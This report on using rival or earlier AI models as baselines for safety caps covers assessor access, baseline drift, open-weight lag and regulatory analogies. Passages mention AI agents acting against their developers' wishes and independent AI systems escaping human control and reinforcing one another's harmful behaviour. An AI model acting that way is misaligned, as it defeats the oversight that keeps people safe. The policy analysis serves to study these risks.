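Transluce's access at OpenAI is narrower than METR's at Anthropic. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the research group's access during the six-week pilot is not "employee-like". OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and decides on its requests for more access, although Transluce will report which requests OpenAI declined. Apollo Research, which has six people at OpenAI for four months, can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

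In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

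None of the four tasks is to compare a model's hazardous knowledge with that of a reference model. Transluce also isn't allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If other assessors accepted the same term, they couldn't publish a comparison between a released model and its unreleased successor, the case where a relative cap would be most useful. Transluce's full findings do go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

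### Comparing models from different companies

A competitor's model is the hardest reference to audit. Outsiders can test a released model through its public interface, but the company's filters may block the questions that matter most. Bowen and colleagues had no access to models without safeguards, so they used chemistry questions mild enough to get past the filters. Outsiders cannot test an unreleased model at all. Details of a rival's safeguards are usually confidential, and publishing them could help attackers get around the safeguards. These limits make it difficult for OpenAI to keep its promise to confirm rigorously that a rival lacks comparable protections, especially if the rival's model is closed.

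An evaluator with access to several companies' models could make the comparison without any company seeing another's secrets. METR had such access for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let it test their most capable internal models. METR was assessing the risk that AI agents inside these companies would act against their developers' wishes. For hazardous biology, an evaluator could similarly test every model on the same questions with the same effort, and publish only whether each model exceeded the reference and by how much.

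*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a broader system of private auditors with secure access to model internals, training processes, company records and staff. The auditors would choose their own measures instead of validating the company's, which would make it harder for a developer to pick a favourable reference model or test. They would disclose financial ties and wait for a set period before moving between auditing and industry jobs. The public might see a redacted report, but company boards and sometimes regulators would get the full version.

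The proposal has four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice. Brundage and colleagues recommend the second, which relies less on companies' own statements, as a near-term goal for leading developers. Only the highest level would let an auditor rule out serious deception by the company, and neither of the top two is technically or organisationally feasible yet. For now, even in a good audit of a reference model, the auditor has to take some of the company's records on trust.

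Governments could provide the access that competitors won't give one another. Bowen and colleagues recommend that government AI security institutes get models without safeguards, under strict security. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic aims to propose, by 15 December 2026, ways for governments to help fund such evaluators and protect their access and independence.

Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to list the assumptions behind their findings, and want the findings to lapse automatically when those assumptions stop being true. For example, a finding that a new model adds little to what a competitor's model already offers would expire as soon as the competitor strengthened its filters or withdrew the model.

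## How baselines drift over successive releases

A model that passes a relative cap can become the reference for its successor. Baseline drift is the rise in what the cap permits as more capable references replace older ones. If each model may exceed the last by 10% and uses the whole allowance, the tenth release reaches about 2.6 times the original level (1.1^10). With an allowance of five percentage points per release, a series of models that starts at 36% on a test of hazardous biology could reach 86% after ten releases without any model breaking the rule.

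### How small steps add up

OpenAI's recent releases show how this could work with real models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into an index of general ability. The table gives the index scores for OpenAI's main general-purpose models.

| Model | Released | Score | Gain over the previous model | Gain over GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | | |
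| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 149.7 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 153.7 | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 156.1 | 2.4 | 6.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 158.2 | 2.1 | 8.2 |

Every release passes if the cap is five points above the previous model, but the last two fail if it is five points above GPT-5. The gain from one release to the next is also hard to measure, because Epoch AI's confidence range for GPT-5 alone runs from about 146 to 158, wider than any gain in the table. The index measures general ability, so these scores don't show how much hazardous knowledge the models gained.

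A limit on each release does little to slow a developer that releases more often. A model 50% above its predecessor would break a 10% cap, but the same developer could reach that level in five releases that each stay within the cap. Drift also speeds up when developers use one another's models as references. If ten companies each raise the level by 1% a month, and each includes the others' increases in its baseline, the level rises 3.3-fold in a year, whereas one company alone would raise it by 13%.

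For a cap on outputs, drift depends on the choice of divergence. Suppose each model stays within k bits of its predecessor in maximum divergence, so that no output becomes more than 2^k times as likely from one release to the next. These factors multiply, so for the nth release and any output y,

pₙ(y) / p₀(y) ≤ 2^k × 2^k × … × 2^k = 2^(nk).

The nth model is therefore within nk bits of the original. With k = 1, ten releases can make an answer up to 1,024 times as likely, so an answer that the original gives once in 10,000 attempts could be one that the tenth model gives about 10% of the time.

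KL divergence gives no such general bound, because it is an average and a rare output contributes little to it. In the invented example below, the original model would be extremely unlikely to produce a certain long protocol.

| Model | Probability of the protocol | KL divergence from the previous model | KL divergence from the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2^−1000 | | |
| First release | 0.1% | 0.99 bits | 0.99 bits |
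| Second release | 16% | 0.96 bits | 159 bits |

Each release diverges from the model before it by at most one bit, but the second diverges from the original by 159 bits. The first release makes the protocol vastly more likely, but its divergence stays small because it still rarely produces the protocol. The second release is then measured against a reference that already gives the protocol this higher probability. A cap on maximum divergence would have blocked the first release, because its log probability for the protocol is about 990 bits higher than the original's.

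### Why every model can look safe

Baselines can also drift across companies. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, by Chen and Alaga, warns that under a post-AI baseline each new model may look safe while the total risk from AI becomes unacceptable. Each developer measures only the risk its own model adds to that of the models already available, and no developer is accountable for the total.

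The effect can be extreme when several developers could each cause the same catastrophe, as in the earlier example of developers who might each build an AI capable of killing everyone. This time, the example starts with a single developer.

| Number of developers | Chance of catastrophe | Added by the last developer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72% | 72 points |
| 2 | 86.4% | 14.4 points |
| 3 | 89.3% | 2.9 points |

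Each of the three developers can take the other two as given and correctly calculate that it adds only 2.9 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe. All three would then meet a cap of three added points, although together they create an 89% chance of catastrophe. Their contributions sum to less than nine points because most of the risk would remain if any one developer withdrew.

Williams and colleagues describe a similar problem in law. A worker spends a career in five asbestos mines, and exposure in any two is enough to cause cancer. Each mine can argue that its lack of protection made no difference, because the other four would have caused the disease anyway. Some courts would still hold every mine liable. Williams and colleagues think AI companies could face similar claims, especially a company that recognised a risk, protected against it, and later weakened the protection because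 a competitor had none.

In 2026, an online dispute arose over whether anyone really reasons this way. One commenter, who said they weren't defending the case for Anthropic's existence, objected that nobody justifies building advanced AI by pointing to a small marginal risk, and that developers build it because they think taking part improves the odds of a good outcome. The critic who had started the dispute replied that they were criticizing marginal risk as an official standard, whatever reasons individual developers have. The company clauses about rivals' models support the critic on this point, since companies use marginal risk in them to decide which safeguards a model needs.

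The dispute also covered how much one developer adds. With three to ten leading developers, simple division suggests that each contributes between a tenth and a third of the total. This can be far too high, since the third developer in the table adds only about a thirtieth. Developers also use similar technology, so if one system proves dangerous the others probably will too, which makes each developer's separate contribution look smaller still. But an extra developer may also intensify competition and lead the others to take more risks, an effect left out of any calculation that holds their behaviour fixed.

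*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* raises a further problem with baselines that include models competitors are only expected to build. Each company could behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to, which helps make that expectation come true. A company could relax its safeguards before any rival had released anything dangerous.

### Sudden and gradual erosion

Williams and colleagues distinguish two ways in which safety standards could fall. One is a race to the bottom, in which a single company drops its safeguards and the others follow to avoid a competitive disadvantage, so the least responsible developer sets the standard for all. If most companies block 95% of dangerous requests and one falls to 20%, a company that promised to be more protective than that developer can block only 25% and still keep its promise.

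The other is slower, and Williams and colleagues call it a "boiling frog" dynamic. Several companies each accept a small increase in risk that looks reasonable in isolation, but no regulator or other body monitors the total. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members are AI companies, calls this danger "risk creep" and adds that an irresponsible release can shift the baseline for everyone.

Both accounts are arguments about incentives, and neither includes measurements of rising risk. There is some evidence that written standards have weakened. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn largely from older high-risk industries. The median score was 18%. They found that some commitments had weakened between versions without a clear justification, and warned that measuring risk against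 competitors could let standards weaken collectively. They didn't show that such comparisons had caused the changes. Companies may also have good reasons to revise a framework, but outsiders can't identify those revisions without a list of changes and an explanation for each.

Measurement error can make the drift worse, because a post-AI baseline uses the riskiest model available. Suppose six rival models would all score 50% on an error-free test, and each takes a real test of 100 questions. Their scores will vary by chance with a standard deviation of five points, and the highest will be about 56% on average. A developer that uses this score as its reference will set its cap about six points too high.

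Williams and colleagues describe other errors that also make it easier for a company to justify weakening its own protections. The company might overestimate what a rival's model can do because it relies on the rival's exaggerated claims. It might also underestimate the rival's safeguards, because some are confidential and others are hard to see from the model's behaviour. Under competitive pressure, the company has little reason to look for these errors.

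### When matching a rival adds no risk

The best reply to these worries is that withholding something freely available protects nobody. For misuse, this depends on attackers knowing about the rival's risky model, being able to switch to it easily, and gaining nothing from using two risky models together. Williams and colleagues doubt all three conditions. An attacker may choose a famous model without realising that an obscure one would help more, and dangerous abilities aren't always public knowledge. Switching is probably easy in most cases, but moving from an online service to an open-weight model can require computing power and technical skill.

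An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose 100 people attempt an attack, of whom 2% would succeed without AI and 10% would succeed with an unprotected model. Only 30 of them know about an obscure unprotected model and can run it. The expected number of successes is

30 × 10% + 70 × 2% = 4.4.

If the company behind a famous, equally capable model now removes that model's safeguards, all 100 can get the same help and the expected number rises to 10. A comparison of test scores would show no added risk.

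The condition about combining models is the least likely to hold, because models have different strengths. Suppose an attack needs both a design and a working laboratory procedure. One model gives an attacker a 90% chance of getting the design right and a 20% chance of getting the procedure right, and for another model these chances are reversed. If the steps are independent, an attacker using either model alone has an 18% chance of completing both, while an attacker using each model for its better step has an 81% chance. A second model can therefore add a lot of risk even if its average score is no higher than the first one's.

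The reply fails more often for harms that grow with the number of users or systems. If two independent AI systems each have a 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one escapes is almost 2%. Williams and colleagues add that several escaped systems might exchange code or reinforce one another's harmful behaviour.

The reply is strongest when the rival model is well known, has open weights, runs on cheap hardware, and is at least as good as the new model at every step of an attack. OpenAI's assessment of gpt-oss compared its test scores with those of downloadable rivals, which is only part of the evidence needed. A developer who relies on the reply should also show that likely attackers know about the rival models and can run them, and should test the models in combination.

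### How fast open-weight models move the baseline

If a post-AI baseline counts only open-weight models, a new capability enters it when somebody publishes the weights of a model that has it. How long a closed developer stays ahead of the baseline therefore depends on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones.

Several groups have measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counts the days since a publicly available closed model first matched an open-weight model's score on a general index. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses METR's data on the length of tasks models can complete. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, and Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, have each published results on hacking.

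| Ability | Measured by | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| General, average since January 2026 | Epoch AI | 4 months |
| General, best model on 3 December 2026 | Raschka | 93 days |
| General, best American model on 3 December 2026 | Raschka | 177 days |
| Length of tasks completed | Mozilla | 4.4 months |
| Hacking, two leading models | AISI | 4 to 7 months |
| Hacking, best model in October 2026 | Barry | 6 to 7 months |

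If a company keeps a safeguard only until an open-weight model matches the ability that made it necessary, then by these figures it would drop the safeguard after roughly three to seven months. Defenders could use that time to fix software flaws, but it is very short for preparations such as developing a vaccine. The baseline also can't easily come back down, since nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded.

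The best open-weight model falls further behind until somebody releases a better one. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when the Chinese company Moonshot released its weights on 4 November 2026, and 93 days behind a month later. A post-AI baseline therefore rises in jumps, and a model that fails against it one day might pass the next because another company has released a better open-weight model.

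The evidence doesn't show a clear trend in the lag. AISI found that the gap in hacking had narrowed from between 6 and 10 months through most of 2025. It tested models on 70 narrow tasks and cautions that the result doesn't predict how future open-weight models will compare. Epoch AI had earlier estimated the general lag at three months, slightly less than its current figure.

These measurements may also make open-weight models look closer than they are. The forum post *how far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones, which developers can't easily train for, and concludes that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. A measured gap of four months would then really be nearly eight. The post adds that some private tests run open-weight models through outside companies whose versions may perform worse, which would exaggerate the gap. A developer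 that relies on public scores could still conclude too early that an open-weight rival has caught up.

The lag says when the baseline catches up with a particular closed model, and the general pace of progress says how far the baseline moves. Mozilla, which promotes open-source software, estimates that the length of task closed models can complete doubles every 5.5 months. If open-weight models followed at the same pace, a cap tied to the best of them would permit tasks

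2^(12/5.5) = 4.5

times as long after a year. Mozilla's own estimate for open-weight models is a faster doubling every 3.9 months, which would give a factor of 8.4. At that rate they would eventually overtake closed models, so the estimate is a poor guide to the long run. With either figure, a developer could respect a post-AI cap all year and still release a far more capable model at the end of it.

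### What railways and medical devices suggest

Relative standards can also become stricter over time. The European transport rule GAMAB takes the existing state of the art as its reference, which in rail safety means a good safety record. If the best existing signalling system allows ten accidents in a given number of journeys and a new one allows eight, the next must allow no more than eight. The permitted risk can therefore fall with each new system but should not rise.

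A post-AI baseline moves the opposite way because it uses the most dangerous model available, so each more dangerous release raises the baseline for the next. An equivalent of the rail rule would compare a new model with the safest existing model that does the same job. That would be much stricter, and it would give developers credit for better safeguards because each improvement would bind their competitors. The comparison is imperfect because railways have many ordinary accidents to count. A safer train is also usually still useful, whereas the knowledge that makes an AI model useful to a virologist may also make it dangerous.

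The rule's full name means "globally at least as good", and the word "globally" may allow trade-offs between risks. Ziosi and colleagues describe a related principle under which a system may carry more of one risk if it reduces others by at least as much. An AI developer might then offset extra help with pathogens by making its model worse at hacking. Ziosi and colleagues note that nobody has settled how to add up such different risks, so for now separate caps for biology and cybersecurity are safer than a combined one.

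American regulation of medical devices relies on chains of comparisons. Instead of running a clinical trial, makers of most moderate-risk devices show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that their device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, known as the predicate. The predicate may have reached the market the same way, as may its own predicate. Some chains go back to devices that went on sale without an FDA safety check, before the law first required this kind of review in 1976.

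Each device in such a chain can differ a little from the one before, so the latest may have little in common with the earliest. The ASR hip implant, made by Johnson & Johnson's subsidiary DePuy, entered the US market on the basis of a comparison with earlier implants. DePuy recalled it in 2010 because too many patients needed a second operation. This case shows that a device can pass the comparison and still fail in patients, but it doesn't show that longer chains lead to more recalls, since devices that passed clinical trials fail too.

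AI models change faster than hip implants, and a developer may go through several generations in a year. But unlike device makers, AI developers can easily run the same tests on a saved copy of the original model and on its latest successor, so they have no practical reason to compare a model only with its immediate predecessor.

### Ways to limit drift

The simplest remedy is to fix the reference at a date, as OpenAI does with the tools available in 2021. The Frontier Model Forum objects that a fixed standard could handicap careful developers if others proceed with weaker safeguards, and that companies may be unable to keep to it without industry-wide or international rules. The Forum's members have an interest in this argument because they would be the ones handicapped, but the problem is real, since a company that stops while its rivals continue may lose customers without making the world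 much safer.

The Forum also objects that threats change for reasons unrelated to AI. Laboratory equipment might become cheaper, for example, and raise novices' success at a dangerous task from 2% to 4%. A developer who compared a new model's results with results from 2021 would wrongly attribute this rise to the model. Developers can avoid the error by holding only the AI part of the baseline constant. The control group would get today's equipment and textbooks but no modern AI, so the difference between the groups would again measure what AI adds.

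A cumulative budget limits the total increase since the original reference. A developer might have five points to spend on a test of hazardous biology, over as many releases as it likes. Releasing more often would then gain it nothing. The natural way to enforce such a budget is to test every model against the original. Splitting it into separate allowances is much harder to check. If a developer expects ten releases, each may add half a point, and by the formula for equivalence tests each comparison would need

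6.18 × 0.5 / 0.005² ≈ 124,000

questions per model. Testing the tenth model directly against the original, with the full allowance of five points, needs about 1,240.

A budget for each company doesn't limit the industry as a whole. If twenty companies each have a five-point budget and their models have different strengths, attackers who combine the models could gain far more than five points. Someone would have to divide an industry-wide budget among the companies and check how much each one uses. Established developers would probably want to keep their shares, and a new company could reasonably object to getting none.

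Reporting absolute and marginal risk together makes drift visible. Chen and Alaga recommend that developers state which baseline they use, disclose more about the factors behind their risk estimates, and prepare to reduce the total risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. A developer might report that a new model adds one point to what attackers can do with existing models and fifteen points to what they could do without AI. If the second figure has risen from nine to fifteen over three reports, readers can see a drift that the first figure doesn't show. Anthropic's policy already requires the company to report on absolute risk.

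A report doesn't stop a release unless somebody has decided how much total risk is too much. Stelling and colleagues found that every company scored below 25% on defining the risk it would tolerate, often because its thresholds used words such as "severe" without a measurable condition. They argue that an explicit limit also makes it easier to notice when a company weakens its standards. Ziosi and colleagues describe a model from UK nuclear regulation, under which a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable. Between those levels, the usual principle in safety management is to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable. Comparing a new design with the last one can help in that middle range by showing whether the new one is better, but it can't justify crossing the upper limit.

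Nobody can yet estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe precisely enough to apply such numbers directly. A developer could instead set an absolute limit on test results or on novices' success in a trial. That limit would be a rough substitute, and tests become outdated, but a competitor's release of a more dangerous model would not raise it.

It also helps to retire references that turn out to be unsafe. The EU's Code of Practice already provides for this. American medical device law is less strict. It disqualifies a reference device, called a predicate, if the FDA has removed it from the market or a court has found it unlawful, but a maker's voluntary recall doesn't by itself prevent other companies from using the device as a predicate.

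If the third model in a series proves dangerous, retiring it as a reference may not be enough. The developer should also re-examine the fourth model, which passed because it resembled the third, and any later model that passed because it resembled the fourth. To do this, the developer needs a record of which model served as the reference for which. The Code reduces the problem by requiring a full risk assessment of newer reference models, which limits how many models in a row can pass by comparison alone.

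When regulators stop accepting an open-weight model as a reference, the change has less effect because attackers can keep using the model. A company could then correctly say that its own model adds little to what attackers already have. Regulators who adopt a strict rule would have to accept that it may sometimes block a model whose release would have changed very little, but the rule would prevent any developer from loosening everyone else's limits by publishing a dangerous model.
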